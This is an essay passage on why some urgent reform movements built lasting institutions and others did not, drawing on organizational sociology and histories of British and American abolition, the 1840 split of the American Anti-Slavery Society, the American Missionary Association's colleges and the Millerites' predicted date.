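# How urgent reform movements built lasting institutions, or failed to

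## What it means for an urgent movement to last

Some reform movements begin with the belief that people must stop a catastrophe or end a grave wrong at once. Abolitionists believed this of slavery, and later campaigners have believed it of nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial intelligence. The organizations they built have fared very differently. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign began in 1979, spread to some 1,800 local chapters and merged into another peace group in 1987, as Kleidman recounts in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (1994). The American Missionary Association, which abolitionists founded in 1846, helped set up colleges for freed people after the Civil War, and several are still open, including Fisk University in Nashville.

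Both began among people who found delay intolerable, so urgency alone cannot explain the difference. Choices about structure, money, membership, goals and discipline may explain some of it. The evidence comes from the histories of abolition, the Millerites (who expected Christ to return in the 1840s), the peace, environmental and climate campaigns, and AI safety.

An urgent movement is one whose members believe that delay will bring catastrophe or prolong a grave wrong. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, define a movement as a set of opinions in a population about what should change in society. A movement organization is a formal body, with a name and officers, that pursues those changes. By these definitions, the civil rights movement was a set of opinions held by a large share of the American public, and the National Association for the Advancement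 of Colored People (NAACP) was one of its organizations. A durable institution is an organization, law, office or profession that keeps doing the movement's work after public attention has fallen. A college or a statute can meet that standard, but a well-known organization that no longer does the work does not.

### Four outcomes

People who say a movement lasted may mean any of four things, each of which can happen without the others: its organization survived, it achieved its goals, its work became part of law or government, or its members carried on elsewhere.

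The National American Woman Suffrage Association, the largest American suffrage organization, disbanded after women won the vote, and many of its members moved into the National League of Women Voters, as Cobble notes in *Women and Politics, 1920–70* (2009). Counting only the organizations that survived would make it look like a failure, even though it achieved its goal. The smaller National Woman's Party survived, and its members spent the following decades working for an Equal Rights Amendment but did not get it into the Constitution.

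A law can also outlive the organization that fought for it. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, whose young organizers registered black voters in the South, had fallen apart by the early 1970s, but the Voting Rights Act of 1965 survived. A victory does not always lead to lasting public programmes, however. Women's organizations won a federal programme for the health of mothers and infants in 1921, but Congress let it lapse in 1929.

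SANE, the committee that campaigned against nuclear tests from 1957, lost volunteers after a political attack and again after a success. When members of Congress accused it of harbouring communists, its leaders gave way, and many volunteers thought their response timid. According to Kleidman, many volunteers left, some for civil rights work, but the organization carried on. A 1963 treaty then banned most tests, a large part of what SANE had wanted, and its numbers of chapters and volunteers fell sharply.

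Some organizations are meant to be temporary. Peace groups launched the Emergency Peace Campaign in 1936 as a two-year effort to keep the United States neutral, and many of its staff worked for subsistence wages, expecting to return soon to their ordinary jobs. Closing on schedule was not a failure, but the campaign can still be judged by what it achieved and left behind. Kleidman distinguishes organizations built to sustain a cause through quiet years from those built to mobilize large numbers quickly, and few organizations do both well. The standing American peace groups could not easily absorb a rush of volunteers, which is one reason they set up separate campaigns. Those campaigns then struggled to keep their volunteers through political setbacks.

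### The drift toward caution

The best-known account of how organizations go wrong comes from two early twentieth-century sociologists, Max Weber and Robert Michels. Weber argued that a gifted founder's following can outlast the founder only by becoming an organization with rules, offices and salaries. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels explained how this change affects democracy, using the German Social Democratic Party as his main case.

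Michels did not object to organization itself, which he called "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong". But ten thousand members cannot deliberate in one hall, so they choose delegates. The delegates' work soon requires knowledge of law and bookkeeping and skill in negotiation, and a delegate picked by lot no longer suffices. The German party opened a school for its officials in Berlin in 1906. Of 141 students whose careers Michels reports, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got posts in it directly after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour, some of them with a grudge against the party. Officials come to know things that members do not. They control the party's newspapers and depend on the party for a living, while the members rely on summary reports. Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

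Rule by a few can be bold, so the argument also relies on leaders' motives. Leaders whose careers depend on the organization choose strategies that keep it safe and avoid provoking the powerful. The organization's survival or easier aims then replace its original aim, a change called goal displacement.

It is unclear how widely this argument applies. Much of the mechanism depends on size, and many urgency-driven organizations have been far smaller than a mass party, although Michels thought the tendency affected every organization, even an anarchist one. Kleidman also cites two counterexamples. Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied an organization whose ordinary members kept taking part for decades, and Jenkins described a case in which the paid leaders were more radical than the volunteers.

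In 1966 Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash developed a theory to account for the exceptions. Their paper grew out of an examination answer that Ash, who later took the name Garner, wrote for Zald's seminar, as the two recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (Garner and Zald, 2012). The seminar had spent much of its time on the limits of the Weber-Michels model. Zald and Ash tried to predict when pressures from inside and outside would lead an organization to vanish, decline, grow, split, merge, turn more radical or become more democratic. They expected organizations with narrow, specific goals to be more likely to vanish after a victory than those with broad ones. They also expected organizations that demand much of their members to suffer more schisms, in which part of an organization leaves to form or join a rival, and those that demand little to fade sooner. These predictions are easier to test against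 a movement's history than an iron law is.

### Money, members and staff

Before the 1970s, sociologists mostly thought movements arose from grievances, when people suffered, came to share a belief about the cause, and acted. McCarthy and Zald doubted that grievances and movements were so closely connected. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to support a movement, which leaves the question of how somebody gathers the money and labour. Their example was the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. A lobbying group that the trade unions had created organized the elderly only after the bill was before Congress.

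McCarthy and Zald distinguish between supporters who would benefit directly from a movement's success and "conscience constituents", who would not. Conscience constituents usually have more to give, and more causes to give it to, so McCarthy and Zald expected them to be fickle. Urgent movements often have to rely on them anyway because the direct beneficiaries can't pay dues, as was usually true of people in slavery and is always true of people not yet born.

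The other distinction is between federated organizations, whose members meet in local chapters that have some say over the whole, and isolated ones, whose supporters deal only with a central office, usually by mail. McCarthy and Zald predicted that income from isolated supporters would be unstable, since donors who have never met another member lose no friendships by stopping. Their gifts compete with other small luxuries and depend on the time of year, their mood and their bank balance. The office therefore has to spend more on advertising. Chapters bind members more closely but also bring quarrels, especially when they include both beneficiaries and conscience constituents.

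McCarthy and Zald also expected older organizations to outlast newer ones as a movement grew and declined, because the older ones already had donors, experienced staff and a reputation. The NAACP had a system for raising money from scattered supporters before demand for civil rights work surged in the 1960s, while newer groups had to build one during the surge.

For this report, the theory's weak point is its assumption that discontent is constant. Public fear of fallout and nuclear war rose and fell with events. McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and based it mainly on American organizations of the left. It probably explains who gained support from public alarm better than it explains why the alarm arose.

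More money usually brings professionalization, the move from volunteers to paid staff in leading and running an organization. Michels's argument suggests that volunteers then become discouraged. In the three peace campaigns of 1936 to 1986, Kleidman found that paid staff sometimes discouraged volunteers and sometimes did their work for them, but also trained volunteers and gave scattered local efforts a common aim. All of this could happen inside one organization. Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers*, used directory listings of American associations from 1965 to 1997 to test the common belief that advocacy groups with staff and no members had crowded out groups with members. The share of memberless groups had not grown, and in the fields of peace, women's issues and human rights, memberless groups had not displaced membership groups. If anything, membership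 groups gave the memberless ones a base to grow from. The data cannot show whether members did more than contribute money.

### Disruption and the quiet years

Piven and Cloward, in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), drew practical advice from Michels's pessimism. They studied four American movements: those of the unemployed and of industrial workers in the 1930s, the southern civil rights movement, and the welfare recipients' movement of the 1960s. They argue that poor people win concessions through mass defiance, such as strikes, rent refusals and civil disobedience, but that the chance to do so is brief and organizers waste it. Organizers "collected dues cards" during strikes and drafted constitutions during riots.

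A permanent organization of the poor needs money and recognition that its members cannot provide, so its leaders turn to officials and wealthy donors, who are unusually willing to help during unrest because they would rather deal with an organization than with a crowd. This is co-optation, in which parties, funders or officials absorb a movement's leaders or demands on their own terms. Once the unrest ends, the support ends too, and most of the organizations collapse. Piven and Cloward argue that the few that survive do so by giving up opposition. They make a partial exception for the industrial unions, which became permanent because of their members' position in mass production and did protect workers.

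Critics attacked both the evidence and the advice. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique of the book, points out that the book's discussion of protest omits many of the cities with the highest relief spending or the highest monthly payments, including Rochester and Racine. This weakens the claim that disruption won the relief. The historian Eric Hobsbawm objected that the poor also need organizations able to carry out policies, and Piven and Cloward's reply to him is weaker than their replies to other reviewers. Their argument is also about people whose only source of influence is the power to disrupt. Lawyers, scientists and rich donors have other sources, and may lose much less by spending hours on a constitution.

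Protest and organization can also help each other. Jenkins and Eckert, whose work Kleidman summarizes, found that wealthy funders responded to the civil rights movement by giving to its moderate, professional organizations rather than its radical grassroots groups. This is one form of the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates. Jenkins and Eckert thought the money also helped to tame the movement.

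Piven and Cloward offer little advice on what activists should do when no unrest is coming. Verta Taylor addressed this problem in *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), a study of the National Woman's Party after the Second World War. Taylor used "abeyance" to mean a period when a small core keeps a movement's people, ideas and contacts together until conditions improve. The party had claimed 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign. By 1952 it had about 1,400, of whom 200 were active, and the press was treating feminism as a kind of neurosis. Yet party members helped to get a ban on sex discrimination into the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and four of them were among the ten people who signed the founding statement of the National Organization for Women.

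The core had held together partly by keeping others out. Alice Paul, its leader, ran it autocratically, and the leadership chose to keep it a small elite, a choice that led to two bitter internal fights and the loss of some remaining members. The traits that Michels deplored may be useful in a bad decade, but they also leave an organization poorly placed to grow when conditions improve. A new organization took in the recruits of the 1960s.

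### What urgency adds

Together, these theories suggest how urgency should affect a movement, though none is specifically about urgency. Alarm should bring in recruits and money quickly, and people who think the danger is near will accept sacrifices they would refuse in an ordinary job. The staff of the Emergency Peace Campaign took subsistence pay for that reason. Alarm can also lead rival groups to cooperate for a while, as pacifists and liberal internationalists did in 1936 and again in 1957.

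The same belief makes slow investments look foolish. In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of how soon AI capable of causing a global catastrophe will exist. Someone who expects such AI in three years has little reason to spend two of them training a successor, and keeping money in reserve seems pointless. If the catastrophe does not come when expected, or the campaign stalls, the organization faces a long wait with tired people and no money saved. A likely result is burnout, in which activists withdraw because they are exhausted and no longer believe their work has an effect.

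Urgency also makes disagreement harder to contain. A less urgent organization can leave a dispute over tactics until the next annual meeting. But when members believe that lives depend on this year's decision, they see a colleague who favours the wrong tactic as an accomplice, and compromise as betrayal. This is consistent with Zald and Ash's prediction about demanding organizations.

Urgency may also make a fragile organization the easiest kind to build. McCarthy and Zald observe that appeals to isolated supporters work by describing the dire consequences of failure. An urgent cause has many such consequences to describe, so it can raise large sums by mail without building a single chapter, but those donations are the most likely to stop when the news changes.

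### The missing failures

Any account of lasting movements has to allow for survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from organizations that still exist. Around 1980 the political scientist Jack Walker surveyed 564 American associations and concluded from their founding dates that citizens' groups had multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s. His survey could not include groups that had already closed. Walker acknowledged that if citizens' groups closed faster than trade associations, they would seem rarer in earlier decades than they had been. His conclusion held up, however, as Walker and colleagues report that later researchers found similar trends in the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory less prone to this bias.

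Histories of single movements have no such directory to check against. The National Woman's Party counts as a case of abeyance because a revival followed. A small, stubborn core that had no revival would have looked much the same to its members, but few people would have written about it. Even the failures scholars study tend to be large. Kleidman chose the three biggest peacetime mobilizations of the American peace movement since the First World War, and could do so partly because the campaigns' papers survive at Swarthmore College and the University of Missouri. A small group that broke up after six months would have left no such records.

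## Abolition: growth, the split of 1840 and what outlived it

### Britain, 1787 to 1839

The British campaign against slavery began in May 1787, when twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London. They decided to attack the slave trade first and leave slavery in the colonies for later. The London societies organized popular support through correspondents in the provinces. *Popular abolitionism in national and regional politics, 1787-1838* (Jones, 1998) calls the campaign the first modern social movement.

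Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Campaigners had hoped that planters who could no longer buy captives would treat the people they held better, and that slavery would then die out. Neither happened, and in 1823 they founded a national society whose aim, as stated in its full name, was only the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery. The colonial assemblies delayed even the mild reforms that London asked for. According to King's College London's *The abolitionists*, the campaigners had concluded by 1830 that only direct legislation from London would free anyone.

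In 1831 the society set up an Agency Committee, run by its younger and more radical recruits, which paid lecturers to tour the country. Within a year the number of affiliated societies rose from 200 to 1,300. The timing helped the lecturers, since nonconformist churches were already demanding emancipation and tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Still, a lecturer who left a committee in each town gave his audience something to do after he had gone.

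Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. Slaveholders received £20 million in compensation, and most freed people had to keep working for their former owners for several years. Some abolitionists thought both terms were wrong. On the evening the Act took effect, in August 1834, the movement's leaders held a celebration dinner at Freemason's Tavern in London. *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013), from the Voluntary Action History Society, recounts that they had little idea what to do next and no plan to help abolitionists in Europe or the Americas.

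Joseph Sturge, one of the radicals, was a Quaker who had campaigned against the compulsory work until it ended in 1838. He brought about the founding of the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society in April 1839. City, University of London's *Anti-Slavery International* quotes its stated object as "the universal extinction of slavery and the slave-trade", together with the protection of freed people in British possessions. The society still exists, now under the name Anti-Slavery International. Anti-Slavery International (2005) lists its earlier names, including the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society from 1909 and the Anti-Slavery Society for the Protection of Human Rights from 1956. In *We are 180 years old…* (2019), the organization takes credit for ending particular systems of slavery in the Belgian Congo, Peru and China and for a large part in the international conventions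 against slavery. An anniversary article is weak evidence of influence, but the organization has plainly kept working against slavery.

The British case fits Zald and Ash's prediction about narrow and broad goals. The 1823 society had a goal that Parliament could meet, and it lost direction once Parliament did. Sturge's society had a goal that nobody could expect to reach soon. Its founders also chose that goal after the Act passed, when they could see what it had left out.

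### Building the American society

Sixty delegates met in Philadelphia in December 1833, a few months after the British Act passed, and founded the American Anti-Slavery Society. They elected Arthur Tappan, a wealthy New York merchant, as president. William Lloyd Garrison, who edited the *Liberator*, an antislavery newspaper in Boston, drafted their declaration.

The society demanded immediate abolition without payment to slaveholders. EBSCO's *American Anti-Slavery Society* traces the demand partly to the failure of gradual schemes and to the British example, but mainly to evangelical religion. Revival preachers taught that a sinner must repent at once. If slaveholding was a sin, a slaveholder had to give it up at once, just as a thief had to give up stealing. "Immediate" therefore described a duty, and the society made no prediction about when slavery would end.

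The society's methods were more gradual than its language. Its constitution, reprinted in part in The Lost Museum's *The Constitution of the American Anti-Slavery Society*, conceded that only the slave states could abolish slavery within their borders. Members would try to persuade their fellow citizens that slaveholding was a crime before God, and would press Congress to use its powers to end the slave trade between states and slavery in the District of Columbia. A separate article committed them to winning civil and religious equality for black Americans. Anyone who accepted the society's principles, gave money and owned no slaves could join and vote at meetings.

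Like the Agency Committee, the society relied on travelling lecturers, whom it called agents. Full-time agents earned between $500 and $1,200 a year, while local agents kept their ordinary jobs and claimed travel expenses. George Thompson, one of the Agency Committee's lecturers, came from Britain in 1834 and spent a year speaking and founding societies across New England and New York. *William Lloyd Garrison, 1805-1879*, a biography by two of Garrison's sons, describes the reaction. The sons are openly on their father's side, but they print many of the original letters. Mobs attacked Thompson in several towns, and a bookstore in Norfolk, Virginia, took subscriptions toward a reward for his head. A Boston newspaper dismissed him as a hired man fulfilling a contract.

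Arthur Tappan and his brother Lewis also backed the society's campaign to mail antislavery papers to ministers, legislators, businessmen and judges across the country, and donors gave $30,000 to support it, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *American Anti-Slavery Society*. Southern mobs broke into post offices to destroy the papers, and some postmasters removed them from the mail. When the society then flooded Congress with petitions, Congress adopted a "gag rule" against considering them, according to Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *American Anti-Slavery Society*.

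A letter that Garrison wrote in May 1838, summarized in Reading Garrison's Letters' *Abolitionist Numbers*, describes the society near its peak. In the previous year the society had taken in $43,000 and spent more than $45,000. It had 38 travelling agents and had printed 646,000 publications. Petitions to the House of Representatives about slavery in the District of Columbia carried the signatures of 213,394 men and 201,077 women, and nearly as many people had petitioned the Senate.

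The number of local chapters grew very fast. O'Neal, in *American Anti-Slavery Society*, gives 400 by 1835, 1,350 by 1838 and 2,000 by 1840, though the Papers of Abraham Lincoln put the 1840 figure at about 1,600. Estimates of individual membership vary more, from just over 100,000 to 250,000.

The higher estimates look doubtful. In August 1837 the *Liberator* went through the society's list of chapters, and The Liberator Files' *Anti-Slavery Societies* reproduces the result. Of 1,006 chapters, 607 had reported their size, with a total of 55,790 members, or about 92 each. At that average, the 1,350 chapters of 1838 would have had about 124,000 members, half the 250,000 the society claimed that year. Two thousand chapters in 1840 would have had about 184,000. Even these figures may be too high, since the chapters that didn't report were probably smaller or less active than those that did.

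On the same assumption, the society's income in 1837–38 came to about 35 cents a member. Members also gave to local and state societies, so this figure understates what they gave in total, but it shows how little of a very large membership's money reached the national office. The office depended on rich donors, above all the Tappans.

### How the society split

The trouble began with money. A banking panic in 1837 started a long depression, and Arthur Tappan's silk business suspended payments that spring. Donations fell, and by the time Garrison wrote his letter the society was already slightly in debt.

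As the society ran short of money, control of the remaining funds mattered more. Its chapters belonged to state societies, which raised funds in their own territory and were supposed to send a share to New York. The national executive committee wanted more control over both the territory and the funds. In early 1840 a subcommittee of Lewis Tappan, James Birney and James Gibbons considered the problem. Tappan and Birney recommended that the national society either take back all its power over the state societies, including their territory and funds, or disband. Gibbons disagreed. The society's newspaper, the *Emancipator*, presented the choice as one between a committee answerable to abolitionists everywhere and a board elected by a single state society. The editor meant the Massachusetts society, which Garrison's friends ran.

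Women's place in the movement had divided members since 1837, when Congregational ministers in Massachusetts issued a pastoral letter against the public lectures of Sarah and Angelina Grimké, two sisters from a South Carolina slaveholding family. Few abolitionists objected to women gathering and signing petitions, which they had done in enormous numbers, but many men objected to women speaking to mixed audiences or helping to make policy. A New England convention gave women equal membership in 1838, and some clergymen walked out. The national society's annual meeting also gave women equal membership in 1839.

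The next quarrel was about party politics. By the late 1830s Birney, a former slaveholder, and several colleagues in New York State believed that moral argument had reached its limit and that abolitionists needed their own candidates. Most state and local societies rejected the idea, and conventions at Albany and Cleveland in 1839 declined to nominate anyone.

Garrison could not have supported such a party in any case. He had come to believe that all use of force was wrong, including force by governments, and that a Christian should therefore refuse to vote or hold office. He called this "non-resistance" and helped found a society for it in 1838. He also attacked the churches for tolerating slavery and questioned whether the Sabbath was holy. In late 1840 he took part in a convention on that question at the Boston chapel of Joshua Himes, by then the chief publicist of the Millerites. Many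 evangelical abolitionists feared that the public would mistake these opinions for the antislavery movement's doctrine. William Goodell, a former friend, published a short piece called "How to Make a Pope", about a leader whom persecution and admirers had led to think himself infallible.

Smith, in *The Liberty Party*, argues that the demand for conformity came from Garrison's opponents, which challenges the view that Garrison broke the society by loading it with other causes. Lewis Tappan wanted to exclude people who opposed political action, while Garrison held that commitment to abolition should be the only test of membership. Two pieces of evidence support Smith. Garrison's ally Edmund Quincy counted only 21 known non-resistants among the roughly 400 people who travelled from Massachusetts to back Garrison in 1840. And once Garrison's side had won, it passed a resolution that the society's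 constitution did not settle whether members had a duty to vote. But the same meeting also condemned the new party's nominations and declared the American church, apart from some small branches, a foe of freedom. Members could disagree with such resolutions, but newspapers would still report them as the society's views. Tappan's worry about that was reasonable, whether or not excluding people was the right remedy.

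By the spring of 1840 the national committee seems to have decided that it would lose control of the society, or that the society was finished. It called in its agents and shut its office. It sold the *Emancipator* to the paper's editor, Joshua Leavitt, who was acting for the New York City society, which the same people ran. It signed over the national society's books and other property to Lewis Tappan and a colleague as security for debts. Wendell Phillips, a Boston lawyer and Garrison's ablest supporter, called the sale of the paper swindling, and Garrison said the society's assets far exceeded its debts. On 1 April a convention of 121 people at Albany, 104 of them from New York State, nominated Birney for president of the United States.

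Both sides then tried to pack the annual meeting, which opened in New York City on 12 May. Any member who turned up could vote, so the contest depended largely on getting supporters there. Garrison's friends chartered a steamboat from Providence, with cheap fares and special trains to meet it, and insisted that black and white passengers travel on equal terms. About 450 people came on it, some 400 of them from Massachusetts. Garrison's opponents had been recruiting in New York City.

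More than a thousand people crowded into a church for the first session. Arthur Tappan stayed away, so Francis Jackson, a vice-president and an ally of Garrison, took the chair and named a business committee of eleven. One of them was Abby Kelley, a Quaker lecturer from Massachusetts. Members challenged the voice vote on her appointment, so tellers counted the votes. Anne Warren Weston, who was there, put the result at about 557 to 451 in a letter that Digital Commonwealth holds. Other accounts give the same total of 1,008. According to The Liberator Files, the printed roll lists only 906 names, so either the clerks missed about a hundred people or some voters were ineligible.

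Lewis Tappan and two ministers refused to serve on the committee. Tappan said that putting a woman on it violated the society's constitution and the customs of civilized society. He and one of the ministers asked those who had voted against Kelley to meet and form a new organization. Smith writes that more than 450 did so, in the basement of the same building. That would be everyone who had voted against her, but some people who disagreed with Garrison stayed in the old society, so the true number was probably lower. The seceders called their organization the American and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society.

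Kelley's majority was 106, about a quarter of the number who had come from Massachusetts on the boat. "It was our anti-slavery boat-load that saved our Society", Garrison wrote to his wife that week, and the numbers support his claim. The society's structure mattered as much as its disagreements. It had well over a thousand chapters, but it let the crowd at one meeting in one city decide who would keep its name, and it didn't give chapters votes in proportion to their size. Proposals for proportional representation had circulated before the meeting, but they came from the committee's side, and the majority voted down every pending amendment except one that let the members elect the executive committee directly.

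The quarrel spread to Britain. Sturge's new society held a world antislavery convention in London that June and refused to seat the American women delegates. Garrison arrived late and sat in the gallery in protest. Phillips predicted that most of the British society would side with the seceders, and Garrison's sons, writing decades later, thought he had been right.

### Whether the split did harm

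Several historians present the split of 1840 as a disaster. O'Neal writes that it weakened the society as its work moved from the national level to states and localities. The Papers of Abraham Lincoln describe the same shift. The University of Texas at Austin's *Divisions within the Anti-Slavery Movement* adds that no single organization could speak for abolitionism afterward.

The split only partly explains the national society's decline, which had begun earlier. Its income had been falling for three years, and its agents had left, its office had closed and its newspaper had changed hands before the vote on Kelley. Even if the society had stayed united in May 1840, it would have had no staff and a large debt, and its work would have passed to the state societies.

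The contrary view is that people who disagreed about methods could do more apart than together. The strongest evidence for this is the Liberty Party, as the supporters of the Albany nominations came to be called. Birney received only 0.3 per cent of the national vote in 1840, but the historian Corey Brooks, whom Smith quotes, found that the party's vote rose every year to 1843 in every free state. In Maine it rose from 195 to 1,662, then 4,080, then 6,746. In Vermont the party's candidate for governor won 7.5 per cent in 1843, and New Hampshire voters sent ten Liberty men to the state legislature.

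This does not mean the party needed the schism. Its founders had nominated Birney six weeks before it, over the objections of most antislavery societies. The two sides also shared members. Samuel Sewall, a Boston lawyer, ran for governor of Massachusetts seven times on the Liberty ticket and stayed in Garrison's organization throughout. Lewis Tappan, who led the walkout, thought at the time that a party was a mistake. The schism probably stopped the two camps from spending each annual meeting on the same argument, and it freed the politicians from a national society that would have kept passing resolutions against them.

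Smith also points out that a one-issue party like this one can grow quickly while committed abolitionists are finding out that it exists, but after that it has to convert people, which takes much longer. The party also had to explain how an abolitionist could swear to uphold a Constitution that required the return of fugitive slaves. In 1843 it answered that the clause was void because it was immoral. Phillips thought this was a trick on voters, most of whom would never learn of the reservation.

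Independent candidates could also do damage. In 1844 Birney won about 15,800 votes in New York, three times the margin by which Henry Clay lost the state, and with it the presidency, to James Polk. Both men owned slaves, but Polk was much keener to annex Texas, where slavery was legal. Some of Birney's voters would otherwise have stayed at home, so nobody can be sure the party decided the election, but it may have helped bring about an outcome abolitionists dreaded.

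The Liberty Party's successors grew by asking for less. Most of its members joined the Free Soil Party in 1848, which opposed the spread of slavery into new territories and ran Martin Van Buren, a former president. Eight years earlier, the meeting that elected Kelley had resolved that no abolitionist could support him without violating antislavery principles. Van Buren won about 10 per cent of the vote. The Republican Party took over the Free Soil position from 1854 and elected Abraham Lincoln in 1860 on a platform that left slavery alone where it already existed. Garrison could fairly call this co-optation, but the Republicans were in power when the Civil War made abolition possible, and their congressmen passed the Thirteenth Amendment. Neither camp had planned for slavery to end through war, so it is hard to give either strategy full credit.

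The American and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society never built a network to match the old one and had faded away by the later 1850s. Garrison's society kept the name and started a new paper, but it was much smaller, with its strength in New England. Judged by these two organizations alone, the split would seem to have ruined the movement, and William Gamson, who later studied many protest groups, found that those that split did tend to fail more often. But the party and a missionary society are reasons to doubt that this split was a failure.

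### The American Missionary Association

In 1839 captives aboard the Spanish slave ship *Amistad* rose against the crew and ended up in American custody. Lewis Tappan and two colleagues formed a committee to defend them, and in 1841 the Supreme Court ordered their release. The committee raised money and sent the survivors home to West Africa. By then it had supporters, experience and a cause, and in September 1846 it joined with other groups at Albany to form the American Missionary Association. Williams (2006) explains in *American Missionary Association* that the founders objected to churches and missionary societies that would not act against slavery, and held that slaveholding was a sin whatever the slaveholder's reasons. The association employed several hundred agents and published a monthly magazine.

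This organization suited the seceders because it was evangelical, on good terms with sympathetic congregations and concerned with practical work. Tappan was its treasurer. For fifteen years it did nothing that would now distinguish it from other antislavery societies.

During the Civil War, the American Missionary Association began teaching people who had escaped slavery. Many had gone to Fort Monroe, which Union troops held on the Virginia coast. There were 900 of them there in July 1861 and more than 10,000 two years later. In September 1861 the association hired Mary Peake, a black teacher from Virginia, who taught her first classes under an oak tree and died of tuberculosis within months. By 1864 the association had 250 teachers and missionaries in the South, according to Amistad Research Center's *The Origins of the American Missionary Association*. It could expand that fast because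 it already had an office, donors and a way to recruit when the army reached the coast. McCarthy and Zald made the same point about the older civil rights organizations a century later.

The association soon decided that training teachers was the most useful thing it could do. By 1876 it had opened fourteen teacher-training and high schools in addition to its colleges. By 1879 its graduates were teaching 150,000 pupils in the South. By 1888 it had trained 7,000 teachers, and most of the people then teaching had never worked for the association itself.

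The American Missionary Association paid for its schools from several sources. The Congregational churches provided $250,000 in 1865, which helped to turn the non-denominational association into a largely Congregational one. For several years it worked with the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency for people leaving slavery, until the Bureau closed in 1872. Students worked on school farms and in workshops to cover part of their fees. A cheese and butter manufacturer endowed Straight University in New Orleans, which took his name. Fisk University in Nashville was close to bankruptcy when its treasurer, George White, took a student choir on tour in October 1871. Audiences showed little interest until the choir, the Jubilee Singers, began to concentrate on the spirituals that enslaved people had sung. Their European tour of 1873–74 brought in $50,000, and their earnings helped to build a permanent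 campus. Local black communities also contributed, and helped to rebuild Trinity School in Athens, Alabama, each of the three times it burned down between 1879 and 1913.

The church money matters to the argument about the split. Garrison's society had declared that the American church should be treated as the foe of freedom and religion until it changed its position. It's hard to imagine the Congregationalists giving that society a quarter of a million dollars, or Garrison asking them for it. Each wing could reach people whom the other had alienated, but only the wing opposed to Garrison could reach the churches.

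The association shared control less equally than its principles called for. Teachers worked under contract and sent in monthly reports, and white northerners long held most of the power on the chartered colleges' boards of trustees. Fisk did not appoint a black president until 1946. But protest could change the association's decisions. In 1867 it opened a school for white children only in Beaufort, North Carolina, and closed it after black residents protested.

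After Reconstruction, the period when federal authorities supervised the defeated South, the association tried to persuade public authorities to take over its primary and secondary schools and accept responsibility for educating black children. It often gave them the land and buildings free to encourage this. North Carolina took many of the schools into its state system in the late nineteenth century. Officials elsewhere in the South were slow to act, and in 1946 the association was still supporting seven schools. The schools it gave up joined segregated systems that spent far less on black children than on white ones, so a transfer did not guarantee that the work would continue to the same standard.

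Fisk, Talladega, Tougaloo, Hampton, LeMoyne-Owen, Huston-Tillotson and Dillard are all still open, and so is Atlanta University in merged form. These colleges had their own charters, property, alumni and sources of income, so they could outlast the association that founded them, which became part of a Congregational mission board in 1937. Some closures were deliberate, such as that of a girls' school in Puerto Rico whose funds the association moved to other work during the Second World War. The colleges are the most durable institutions that American abolitionists built, although nobody at the 1840 meeting had proposed them.

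### Dissolving the society, 1865 to 1870

Garrison's society met in New York in May 1865, a month after the main Confederate army surrendered. Congress had passed the Thirteenth Amendment to abolish slavery, and enough states looked likely to ratify it. Garrison proposed that the society dissolve. He thought it absurd to keep an antislavery society going once slavery was dead, and he urged members to join the wider public in the associations already helping freed people.

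Phillips opposed him because the amendment was not yet law, and freed people without the vote would be at the mercy of legislatures controlled by their former owners. Frederick Douglass, the best-known abolitionist to have escaped from slavery, agreed that slavery would not be over until black men could vote. Both sides could cite the society's constitution. One article gave the society's object as the entire abolition of slavery, which was nearly complete, but the article on equality described work that had hardly started.

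Members rejected Garrison's proposal by 118 votes to 48. The 166 votes cast were about a sixth of the number cast on Kelley in 1840. Garrison declined another term as president, and Phillips replaced him. At the end of the year Garrison closed the *Liberator* after 35 years.

The society's main demand under Phillips was votes for black men. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids the states to deny the vote on account of race, became part of the Constitution in early 1870, and the society dissolved that April. Phillips, who had won the argument in 1865, now accepted a version of Garrison's reasoning, treating a different amendment as the end of the society's work.

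The timing was poor. Freed people had received almost no land, though Phillips had argued that they needed it. Armed groups were already attacking black voters, and the amendment did not rule out poll taxes or literacy tests. From 1890 southern states used both to remove most black men from the voter rolls. A few hundred ageing abolitionists could hardly have prevented that, and many went on working as individuals or through the missionary schools. But the country no longer had a national organization, with officers, a newspaper and a list of supporters, whose job was to object. It got one in 1909, when a public appeal written by Garrison's grandson, Oswald Garrison Villard, launched the NAACP.

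## The Millerites and the failure of a predicted date

The Millerites, who were active across New England in the same years as the abolitionists, predicted that Christ would return in about 1843 and bring the world to an end. American abolitionists demanded immediate action but never said when slavery would end. The Millerites thought that anyone who had not repented by their date would be lost, so they saw an urgent need to warn people, even though they neither hoped nor wished to prevent the end of the world.

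### The prediction and the campaign

William Miller was a farmer and lay Baptist preacher with little schooling. In *America's Advents*, Ryrie (2017) recounts that he gave up Christianity as a young man after reading Enlightenment attacks on the Bible. He came back to it after fighting at Plattsburgh in 1814, where the Americans won against heavy odds. He then set out to resolve the Bible's apparent contradictions by himself, and promised to return to scepticism if he failed.

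Miller based his prediction mainly on a verse in the Book of Daniel, which says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He read each day as a year, as interpreters had done since at least the twelfth century, and took the cleansing to mean Christ's return. He counted from an order to rebuild Jerusalem in 457 BC and subtracted 457 from 2,300 to get 1843. (The count should end in 1844, because there was no year zero.) His calculations from other verses also gave 1843, which made him more confident. But he had found them after many false starts, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

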